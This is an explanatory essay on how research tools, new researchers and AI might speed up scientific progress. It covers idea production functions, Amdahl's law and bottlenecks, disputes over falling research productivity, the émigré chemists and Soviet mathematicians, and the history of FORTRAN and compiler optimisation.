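# Research Tools and New Researchers as Causes of Faster Research

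## How a tool or a new researcher can speed up research

Economists often treat research as a kind of production, in which people, instruments and money are the inputs and improvements in some measurable quantity, such as transistors per chip, bushels of corn per acre or length of life, are the outputs. Research can go faster because each researcher has better tools or because there are more researchers. Compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions), chip design software and DNA sequencers are clearly tools, while emigrating scientists reduce the number of researchers in one country and increase it in another. AI systems that write code, prove theorems and choose experiments are harder to classify, and forecasts of how far AI will accelerate science depend heavily on how forecasters classify them.

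A tool can multiply one researcher's output many times without speeding up the field nearly as much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not grown faster by anything like that factor.

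The research growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever a field is trying to improve. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it. The number of effective researchers is the number of unaided human researchers who would produce the same output as the present people, tools and AI systems together. For example, 100 people whose software lets them do the work of 300 count as 300 effective researchers. A level effect is a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old growth rate from a higher starting point. A growth effect is a lasting change in the research growth rate.

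### The idea production function

Economists usually write the link between researchers and progress as an "idea production function". One common form is:

growth of A = θ · S^λ · A^−β

Here A is the thing the field wants to improve, such as transistors per chip, and the left side is the research growth rate. S is the number of effective researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ (lambda) measures how much people lose by working on the same problems at once. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth; with λ = 0.75, it multiplies growth by only 1.68, because some researchers duplicate others' work. β (beta) measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as A rises. With a fixed staff, percentage growth stays constant if β is zero and slows as A rises if β is above zero.

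Suppose now that the number of researchers grows at a rate n each year. S^λ then grows at λn. If A itself grows at a rate g, the term A^−β shrinks at βg. The research growth rate holds steady only when these two movements cancel, that is when λn = βg, and so

steady growth g = λn/β.

The result depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, but not on the number itself or on θ. The field also returns to this rate after a disturbance. When A grows faster than λn/β, problems get harder faster than new researchers arrive, so the growth rate falls.

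With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and n = 4%, steady growth is 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. These values are illustrative, though β is not far from what American economy-wide data imply. If a new tool causes a one-time tenfold increase in effective researchers, growth jumps to about 7%, since 10^0.75 is about 5.6. Growth then falls, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner.

| Years after the tool arrives | Research growth rate | Level of A, compared with no tool |
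|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 1.60 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.89 |
| Long run | 1.25% | 2.05 |

The tool has a level effect. A ends up about twice as high as it would have been, while the growth rate returns to its original value and is almost there after half a century. A staff that grows by 4% a year needs about 58 years to become ten times as large, so the tool eventually puts the field about 58 years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

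A tool that improves every year has a growth effect, which lasts as long as the improvement does. If the tool adds 6% a year to effective researchers on top of the 4% from hiring, n in the formula is the sum, 10%, and steady growth rises to about 3.1%. To hold the field's growth at 7% permanently, the tool would have to add about 18.5% every year.

In a field that makes its own tools, a rise in A can increase the number of effective researchers. If that number rises by k per cent for each one per cent rise in A, then β − λk replaces β in the formula, and growth accelerates without limit once λk exceeds β. With the values above, k must be greater than 3.2, which means each doubling of A must multiply effective researchers by more than nine.

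One argument that AI will greatly accelerate research rests on the growth of n. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. They expect the combined growth rate to rise enormously once the AI total rivals the human one. In the formula, this would be a larger growth effect than any earlier tool has had. The argument holds only if AI labour counts as research labour in every part of the work, which depends on the steps AI does not speed up.

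### Bottlenecks, complements and substitutes

A bottleneck is a step that a tool does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. Computer engineers have a simple rule for it, Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Let half the work become 8 times faster. The untouched half still takes 0.5 of the old time and the other half now takes 0.0625, together 0.5625, so the whole is 1.78 times faster. If the tool were infinitely fast the whole would be 2 times faster, never more.

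In the worked example, a tool that makes half of every researcher's work 8 times faster multiplies the effective number of researchers by 1.78. Growth rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%, then drifts back. The gain in A is spread over decades, and in the long run A is about 20% higher than it would have been without the tool.

Jones turns this reasoning into a general model of AI in research. He treats a research project as a set of tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, including AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only where the machine produces more per dollar than a person. How much AI speeds up a field then depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the slow tasks limit the gains from the fast ones.

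The last of these is the bottleneck parameter, a number that determines which kind of average combines the tasks. At 1, it is the ordinary average, where strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. At −1, it is the harmonic average, which is Amdahl's law, and at minus infinity the slowest task alone determines the overall speed. Jones believes that −1 is about right for a typical field. His evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median near −1 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence on AI. Jones's regression example also suggests a value below 1, because many-thousandfold gains at one important task would have transformed the field if the tasks combined as an ordinary average.

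Jones calculates a ceiling by setting the parameter to −1 and assuming that machines take a third of research spending, roughly the share that official figures give for everything other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times faster. Removing a third of the work makes the whole 1.5 times faster, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory then moves the third of its budget that it no longer needs for machines to the human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, centrifuges or buildings, the ceiling falls to 1.44.

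A complement makes the researcher's work more valuable. When machines improve at the tasks they already do, the remaining human tasks become the scarce part of the process, and in Jones's model a growing share of the budget goes to people. A substitute does the researcher's work instead. Suppose that people did half of all tasks and AI now takes over nine tenths of those, performing them no better on average than existing machines perform theirs. Labour's share of spending then falls from two thirds to about a tenth, and progress doubles. If the machines also become infinitely productive, the ceiling on the speedup rises from 2.25 to 225. If AI takes over only a quarter of the human tasks, the ceiling is 4. However intelligent the machines are, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI does roughly half of what human researchers now do.

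A new human researcher can, by assumption, do every task, including the one holding the field back, whereas most tools can do only some. For this reason, Jones cares more about the share of tasks a tool can do than about how well it does them. He expects this share to vary by field, because cognition makes up nearly all of pure mathematics or software design, while progress in drug development and particle physics has to wait for experiments.

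The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but new tools can create new tasks for people, as Bronwyn Hall remarks in a discussion that Jones cites. Computing transformed particle physics, for example, but people still do a large share of the important work there. The model also describes only the immediate gain. Jones notes that where progress gets harder as a field advances, later gains will be smaller than the first ones, as the worked example shows.

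### Whether research productivity falls

All of this assumes that β is above zero. For much of the period since 1990, growth theorists used models in which it is zero, so that a permanent increase in researchers raises growth permanently. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Bloom, Charles Jones of Stanford and colleagues, tested whether β is zero. Jones had proposed a model with diminishing returns in 1995. The paper looked at single products because defenders of constant productivity could explain the economy-wide figures by suggesting that researchers spread themselves over ever more products, so that the number per product, and the growth each team achieves, stays the same.

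They calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an outcome by research effort, which they measure as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. They call this measure of effort the effective number of researchers, but it differs from the quantity defined above. It counts a computer as the number of researchers whose wages would add up to its price, however much research the computer makes possible. A tool that is worth far more than it costs therefore appears in their data as higher research productivity, not as extra researchers.

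The chip industry is the strongest example that Bloom, Jones and colleagues give. From 1971 onward, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), which amounts to growth of 35% a year. They measured research effort by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending went to semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose by a factor of 18 while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Had productivity been constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold. The estimated fall is a factor of 8 with a narrower count of relevant spending, and about 350 if only Intel is counted. The version in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) keeps the figure of 18.

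For the American economy as a whole, the outcome is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort; slower TFP growth contributes less than a factor of 2. At this pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Research productivity has also mostly fallen for crop yields, cancer, heart disease and listed firms. But one of two measures for cotton improved, and research productivity for some cancers rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling, which suggests that a young line of research can get easier for a while.

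Chips also show that research productivity can fall even when a field is not running out of ideas. Dividing the 7% yearly fall by the 35% growth gives a β of 0.2, against 3.4 for the economy as a whole, so chip research has unusually mild diminishing returns. Its productivity fell so quickly because demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for an ever larger research effort.

Critics dispute the use of percentage growth to measure research productivity. In *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) replied to an early draft that put the increase in chip researchers at a factor of 25. He pointed out that some 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times denser, and he was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. He questioned why anyone should expect constant percentage growth. In *Issues with Bloom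 et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue that if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose some 64,000-fold in the same data. They add that Bloom and colleagues change units between cases, using percentages for chips and years of life saved for medicine.

American corn illustrates the disagreement. According to an OECD chapter on the dispute, research on US agriculture stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% in percentage terms, but did not slow when measured in bushels.

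In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print, Bloom and colleagues grant that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because rising living standards depend on percentage growth, and they had already conceded in their paper that a better title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, because the objection counts against the word "ideas" but not against the measured relation between staff and percentage growth. Still, it helps to state the measure whenever one asks whether a tool sped up a field, since a tool that adds a constant number of bushels a year will look like a lasting increase in growth when measured in bushels and a fading one when measured in percentages.

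Guzey and colleagues raise two further objections about the data. They call TFP useless as a measure of innovation because in the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, and in Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. This seriously weakens the economy-wide result but not the chip result, which doesn't use TFP. On chips, Guzey and colleagues show that four adjustments would reduce the factor of 18 to one half. They count only semiconductor research (which reduces 18 to 8, as Bloom and colleagues had already found), halve the figure because semiconductors now have many other uses, divide by four to account for talent lost to software, and halve again to account for ageing, bureaucratic firms. The last three numbers are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed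 constant.

Nintil, a blog on science and technology, recalculated the chip case from Bloom and colleagues' spreadsheets. It had good reason to suspect that Intel, which dominates the spending, might simply have become worse at research than its competitors. So the blog dropped Intel and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, from 1995 to 2015. Effort still rose about eightfold, whether one deflates the spending by wages or by consumer prices. That is a steeper rise than 18-fold in forty-three years. Nintil concluded that the result stands and turned to the model instead. A modern particle collider is harder to build than the Curies' laboratory was, but its builders have computers and better materials. Nintil could not explain why the difficulty of projects should grow faster than the power of the tools. Bloom and colleagues measure the net effect of the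 two but don't explain it either.

The newest challenge to the view that research productivity is falling is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady, but the growth that firms had apart from their patents declined. Patents are an imperfect count of inventions, because a firm can divide one invention among several patents, and the study does not cover the chip case, where the outcome is physical. But if it is right about the wider economy, part of the apparent fall in research productivity happens after the research is over. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues that even if AI produces many new ideas,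 growth might not rise much if, for instance, ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest.

### The missing counterfactual

Nintil's question about tools exposes a gap in all these figures, which don't separate how much tools help researchers from how difficult the research is. The chip figure is net of any help from tools. If tools contributed nothing between 1971 and 2014, the difficulty of a doubling rose 18-fold. If better instruments and design software made each dollar of effort ten times as productive, difficulty rose 180-fold and the tools offset most of the increase. The growth rate is 35% a year in both cases.

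For the same reason, a constant growth rate doesn't show whether tools helped. In the worked example, hiring at 4% a year gives steady growth of 1.25%. Hiring at 2% a year, with tools that add another 2%, gives the same growth rate. Without the tools, growth in the second case would fall toward 0.6%. Someone who saw decades of new instruments and no acceleration in that field would be wrong to conclude that the instruments had no effect.

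Timing can help somewhat with the problem, since growth should jump and then decline when a tool arrives suddenly. But most tools spread slowly. If the tenfold gain in the example comes evenly over twenty years, growth peaks at about 3.8% instead of 7%, and a bump of that size in a noisy series is easy to miss or attribute to something else. Engineers can also estimate what a project would have cost with the old methods, as the chip industry has done for its designers, but such estimates assume that someone would have attempted the project without the new methods. Comparing fields that adopted a tool with fields that did not is difficult because researchers adopt tools where they expect them to be useful.

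The cleanest comparisons come from events outside science. When a government dismisses scientists, or a border opens and scientists can leave, the number of researchers changes in some specialities and hardly at all in others, for reasons that have little to do with how promising each speciality was.

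## What happened when scientists were removed or added, 1933 to the 1990s

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after coming to power, the Nazi government ordered the retirement of all civil servants whom it did not consider Aryan. The order covered university professors, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. Austrian universities made similar dismissals after Germany annexed the country in 1938. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, count 93 dismissals among 535 professors and lecturers in chemistry at German and Austrian universities, or 17.4%. The government dismissed these people for their ancestry, their spouses or, in a few cases, their politics, not for their research. Allied bombing during the Second World War also damaged university buildings without regard to the research done in them.

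### Lost scientists and lost buildings

Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used the dismissals and the bombs to separate the contribution of scientists from that of buildings and equipment. An ordinary comparison between departments can't do this, because a successful department attracts both good scientists and money for laboratories. Waldinger instead compared departments by how many scientists they lost and, separately, by how much bomb damage they suffered.

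Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. If output across departments followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and to about the 48th after losing the physical capital. The bombed departments eventually recovered, but those that lost scientists were still behind in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists was particularly harmful.

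Bomb damage was temporary because universities could rebuild their laboratories, but the dismissals had a lasting effect even though universities could fill the vacant chairs. According to Moser and colleagues, who summarise Waldinger's related work, the affected departments hired weaker scientists afterwards. The professors who stayed did not publish noticeably less once their colleagues had gone, but doctoral students in mathematics did worse after losing their teachers. The dismissed scientists had apparently mattered more for hiring and training new scientists than for their colleagues' daily work.

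The fourfold gap between people and buildings probably doesn't hold for all kinds of equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. Research also relies much more on expensive instruments such as particle accelerators than it did in the 1940s, so Waldinger's comparison is a better guide to the science of that period than to a modern laboratory.

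### The émigré chemists

Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 found professional work in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Moser and colleagues studied how the chemists who went to the United States affected invention there. They identified the chemists' fields from their US patents, which the Patent Office sorts into technology classes. Sixty classes contained at least one patent by an émigré. Another 106, which served as the comparison group, contained patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. For each class and each year from 1920 to 1970, they counted the patents of American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

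In the émigré classes, the average rose from 149 patents a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the comparison classes, it rose only from 218 to 249. After adjusting for foreign patenting in the same class, the age of the technology and agreements among firms to pool their patents, Moser and colleagues found about 75 extra patents per class per year, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes. Their journal article, *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014), gives the same percentage.

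The émigrés may have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, and the émigré classes were about four years younger than the others on average. Moser and colleagues therefore predicted where the émigrés would be active from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with a later career in America in mind. By this method the increase was 71%. The researchers think the first estimate, 31%, may have been too low because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of some of the best American positions and because British universities had taken many of the most prominent scientists. But the second estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from roughly 23% to 118%, which includes the first estimate.

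Trends from before 1933 are a more serious problem. When Moser and colleagues let each class continue on its own earlier trend, the estimated gains stayed about the same size, but many of the yearly figures were no longer statistically significant. In the version that uses the dismissed chemists' old fields, the gains also shrank. The émigrés very likely increased American patenting, but the 31% figure could be too high.

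The 26 professors cannot account for the whole increase. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per professor, counting a patent once for every class it belongs to. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields are a proxy for the fields of a much larger group of migrants. They traced 34 younger chemists who also went to the United States, and two thirds of the patents this group obtained after 1933 fell entirely within the professors' fields. The 31% increase therefore reflects the arrival of an unknown number of scientists, and dividing it by 26 would greatly exaggerate one scientist's effect.

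The gain came from inventors who were new to these fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. About 58 additional American inventors entered each émigré class every year, an increase of 35%. Three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so most of the growth in these fields did not come at the expense of other fields in the sample. Moser and colleagues also followed 210,410 people who had patented before 1933. Those who had done more of their work in émigré fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent afterwards.

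Joint patents show one way people entered émigré classes. Forty-seven inventors shared at least one patent with an émigré. They had 8 patents in the sample before 1933 and 568 afterwards, including 469 that fell only in émigré classes. Some of this shift is automatic, because the class of any patent shared with an émigré counts as an émigré class, and some of the 47 were probably just starting their careers. But only 134 of their patents were joint work with émigrés. A further 154 people patented with one of these collaborators, though not necessarily with an émigré. The share of this second group's patents that fell only in émigré classes rose from 37% before 1933 to 72% afterwards.

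The timing also fits this explanation. The estimated effect was close to zero before 1933 and peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the professors were retiring. A tool that only made existing chemists faster would have raised the output of established inventors, and would have done so sooner.

### The Soviet mathematicians

Mathematics needs little equipment, and a published proof is available to everyone, so one might expect new people to benefit the field greatly. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) tested this with the mathematicians who left the Soviet Union as it collapsed.

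For decades, the Soviet authorities had opened mathematicians' letters and required special permission to publish abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different fields. Americans wrote about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields in anticipation of Soviet competitors arriving. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose fields overlapped heavily with Soviet mathematics with those whose fields did not, before and after 1992.

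More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They equaled just over 1% of the 29,392 mathematicians already there, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been strongest, émigrés came to write about 12% of the papers published in the United States.

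The American mathematicians who had the most to learn from the Soviet émigrés, because they worked in the same fields, published less after the émigrés arrived. Borjas and Doran estimate that someone whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than someone whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what an average American mathematician published in that time. Almost nobody's fields matched perfectly, so the typical loss was smaller. The quarter of Americans whose fields overlapped most with the Soviet mix also wrote roughly a fifth fewer highly cited papers. Those who wrote papers with an émigré did not see that decline, but they did not write more highly cited papers than before, and they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

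Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to a shortage of posts, journal space and readers' attention. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty at American mathematics departments that award PhDs grew only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading departments the number fell. The chair of Harvard's department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all refused. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in one year's hiring survey, while unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%. Young mathematicians in Soviet-style fields were the most likely to stop publishing. Many others moved to universities where people published much less research.

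Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers the existing American mathematicians would have published if no Soviet mathematicians had come. They made a short-run forecast from careers before 1992 and a long-run estimate from the full period.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from existing American mathematicians without the influx | 9,482 | 7,547 |
| Actually published by existing American mathematicians | 8,875 | 7,399 |
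| Published by Soviet émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from the expected number | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In the short run, the Americans' losses were larger than the émigrés' additions. In the long run, taking the estimate at face value, about two thirds of the émigrés' papers were a net gain. Adding researchers did not add papers in proportion, because the Americans lost academic posts and journal pages. This differs from the duplicated work that λ represents, since the Americans were not repeating Soviet proofs.

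This result is weaker evidence against adding researchers than it appears. If journals have a fixed number of pages, the number of papers can hardly rise, however much mathematics improves. Borjas and Doran therefore also counted citations and found a gain of about 4%, which was again not significant, but readers' limited attention also restricts citations. The totals in the table cover only émigrés and people who were already working in the United States before the influx. They leave out everyone who entered mathematics later, and new entrants accounted for the whole gain from émigré chemists.

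Borjas and Doran looked at later students separately. Those with Soviet émigré advisers went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of doctoral students had an émigré adviser, and students of Americans in Soviet-style fields did worse than before. By a rough calculation, the influx slightly reduced the number of papers the average student published.

Chemistry and mathematics also differed in what newcomers needed. A chemist with a new process could take it to a company and patent it, and the number of patents wasn't fixed. A mathematician needed one of a nearly constant number of university posts. Established researchers gained nothing in either field, but chemistry had room for more people and mathematics had very little. Comparisons between countries point the same way. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those working in Soviet-style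 fields lost more output where more émigrés arrived and where local mathematicians depended more on international journals. This is a small sample, however, and the pattern is much weaker across all 26 countries that Borjas and Doran examined.

These episodes all involved small changes in the number of scientists. The dismissals removed about a sixth of German and Austrian chemists. Israel received émigrés equal to 12% of its existing mathematicians, and the earlier work of Sweden's newcomers had about 17% as many citations as the work of its whole existing community. No country's research staff doubled, whereas the worked example above assumes a tenfold increase. Most of the scientists also moved between countries, so gains in the United States were partly offset by losses elsewhere. Papers and patents measure how much researchers produced, which may differ from how quickly their fields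 improved.

### What a researcher brings that equipment does not

A field can depend heavily on the problems a few people choose, as it did in Soviet mathematics. Andrey Kolmogorov, who produced important results in probability from the 1930s onward, built a school at Moscow State University. One of its students, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem while still young and later founded a new branch of geometry. The Soviet Union was still unusually strong in several related fields in the 1980s. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott had a similar influence on the study of manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension), where Soviet mathematicians never built a comparable body of work. Borjas and Doran attribute these differences mostly to the accident of who had worked where, and less to state funding.

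Equipment did influence the choice of field in one case, since Soviet mathematicians did little computer science partly because they had less money for machines. A machine can make a line of research possible, but people still have to decide that it is worth pursuing and persuade others to join them. Jones's model treats research as a set of tasks within a given project, so it cannot include the émigré chemists' largest contribution, which was to bring other people into their fields.

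People also carry knowledge that others fail to get from publications. Many Soviet journals had been available in translation in the West since 1949, but American mathematicians made little use of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American citations going to pre-1990 Soviet papers rose 40% above its earlier trend. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. He got help from Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet mathematician who had come to Harvard, and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

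## Compilers and programming languages since 1957

A computer's processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number within memory. A compiler is a program that translates a programming language, which is a more convenient notation, into a long series of these instructions. Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote the instructions themselves, either as numerical codes or in assembly language, which gives each code a short name but still needs roughly one line per instruction. On many machines, programmers had to combine simpler operations to handle decimal fractions or step through a list of numbers, and everything had to fit into a tiny memory. John Backus led the IBM team that wrote FORTRAN, the first compiler that scientists used widely. In a 1978 talk, *Transcript of Presentation*, he recalled that these conditions made programming "really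 a black art".

Programming was also expensive. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) writes that a computer centre in 1954 usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three quarters of the cost of running the machine, and that share would grow as computers got cheaper.

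People called the early remedies "automatic programming". Most of these systems made the computer five to ten times slower, and some of their promoters claimed they had an almost human understanding of what the user wanted. By 1954, most programmers believed that no machine could write an efficient program.

### Less work for each program

IBM began work on FORTRAN in 1954 and distributed it in April 1957, after about 18 person-years of effort. Users wrote formulas in a notation close to algebra, so solving a quadratic equation took one line. The compiler worked out the order of the steps and where to keep each number.

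*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, so he traced the mistake to one of his statements and rewrote it. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The IBM team admitted that a single case chosen by a system's makers is seldom a good measure of the system's usefulness. But across the first problems programmed in FORTRAN, each statement replaced between 4 and 20 instructions, and coding time fell by a similar factor.

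The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of its costs. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that a working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. George Ryckman, who ran computer operations at General Motors Research Laboratories when FORTRAN arrived, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that programming and coding effort there fell by a factor of 5 to 10, but the total cost of a typical programming job, including computer time, fell by a factor of only 2.5.

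Amdahl's law accounts for a gap of this size. If coding made up three quarters of the cost and became five times faster, the total cost would fall by a factor of 1 / (0.25 + 0.75/5) = 2.5. Ryckman's figures also leave out the time people spent formulating the problem, which FORTRAN did little to shorten, so the gain for a whole piece of research must have been smaller.

Computer time became the next bottleneck. At General Motors, programs of more than 300 or 400 statements usually cost too much to compile, test and compile again, and the computer often broke down before a large program had finished. In 1958 IBM released FORTRAN II, which removed much of this restriction on program size by letting programmers compile the parts of a program separately.

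### Faster programs

A compiler can also make the finished program run faster by rearranging the calculation so that the processor has less to do, which programmers call optimisation. The IBM team put most of its effort into optimisation because Backus thought people might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. The compiler rearranged some programs so drastically that the team at first suspected errors. Users found that compiled programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones, and according to Backus, no other compiler handled loops as well until the middle or late 1960s.

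In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed what people now call Proebsting's law, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reproduces his reasoning. He took the total gain from optimisation research to be how many times faster a set of programs runs with the compiler's optimisation switched on than with it switched off. He assumed that programs ran 4 times faster after 36 years of research, which is two doublings, or about 4% a year, compared with about 60% a year for hardware.

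Kevin Scott (2001) ran the experiment in *On Proebsting's Law*, using standard test programs on a workstation. A 2022 blog post of the same title compared versions of one compiler from 2010 and 2020 on a library of graphics code.

| Comparison | Speedup | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption, 36 years | 4 | about 4% |
| Scott, ordinary programs, 45 years | 3.3 | 2.8% |
| Scott, scientific programs, 45 years | 8.1 | 4.9% |
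| 2020 compiler against 2010 compiler | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1 to 2% |

Scott's figure for scientific programs is probably too high. He used one company's compiler for the optimised programs and a different, free compiler for the unoptimised ones, so some of the difference may not come from optimisation. Two of the nine programs also sped up about 17-fold, which raises the average; the median is 5.9. His figure for ordinary programs may be too low, because the compiler still did some optimisation when he switched optimisation off.

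Neither Proebsting's calculation nor Scott's shows when the gains came. Both divide a total by the number of years, which makes a large early gain look like steady growth. Since the FORTRAN compiler was already optimising heavily in 1957, much of the total probably came early. The comparison of the 2010 and 2020 compilers tests recent progress more directly, and it showed less than half the growth that Proebsting's law predicts. The newer compiler also took about twice as long to compile. But the test code came from a single library whose author had already tuned it carefully by hand, so there was less left for a compiler to improve.

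Even at 4% a year, compiler improvements contributed little to the speed of computing. Scott calculated that a compiler 25 years out of date would make a program about 2.5 times slower, while a computer of the same age would make it almost 80,000 times slower. In his slides *Disruptive Programming Language Technologies*, Proebsting (2002) called optimisation the least important open problem in programming languages and programmers' productivity the most important. He pointed out that recently adopted languages such as Perl, Python and Java offered almost no advance in optimisation. Their users accepted slower programs in return for easier programming, and faster chips compensated for the lost speed.

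The two kinds of gain are harder to separate than this suggests. Proebsting challenged his audience to name one significant software product that would have failed without compiler optimisation. FORTRAN may have been one in 1957, since few people would have used it for its convenience if its programs had been slow. The computer scientist Bill Pugh, whom Scott cites, defended optimisation research because it lets programmers use convenient language features without slowing their programs.

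### Accidental and essential difficulty

Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) makes the best-known argument that programming tools have limited benefits. Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, divided the difficulties of writing software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the machines and languages of the day, such as keeping track of memory addresses. Essential difficulties lie in deciding exactly what the program should do, designing parts that work together, and testing that design. He thought high-level languages such as FORTRAN had helped programmers more than any other advance, and wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But he argued that they had removed only accidental difficulties, and predicted that no single new development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

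By Amdahl's law, a tool that removed all the accidental difficulty could bring a tenfold gain only if that difficulty made up at least nine tenths of the work.

If a program took 100 days to write in assembly language, a fivefold gain would bring this down to 20 days, so at least 80 of the original days must have been accidental. That is plausible for 1957, when, according to Backus and colleagues, working out the general plan was often a small job compared with turning it into instructions. A second fivefold gain would be possible only if at least 16 of the remaining 20 days were also accidental. Brooks therefore expected each new language to bring a smaller gain than the first. He had more hope for object-oriented programming, a way of organising programs around self-contained parts, than for the other fashionable techniques of the time, but doubted that even this would bring a tenfold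 gain. He did not expect one from artificial intelligence either, though coding agents are now a much harder test of that judgement.

In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, the programmer Dan Luu disputes Brooks's argument. He reads Brooks as believing that at least half of the remaining difficulty was essential, so all later tools combined could bring at most a twofold gain. The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the essential share, which Brooks estimated from experience.

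The share can also change when tools improve. People often find out what they want from a program only after trying one, and Brooks himself recommended building quick prototypes to establish the requirements. Faster coding makes prototypes quicker to build, which can shorten the essential part of the work.

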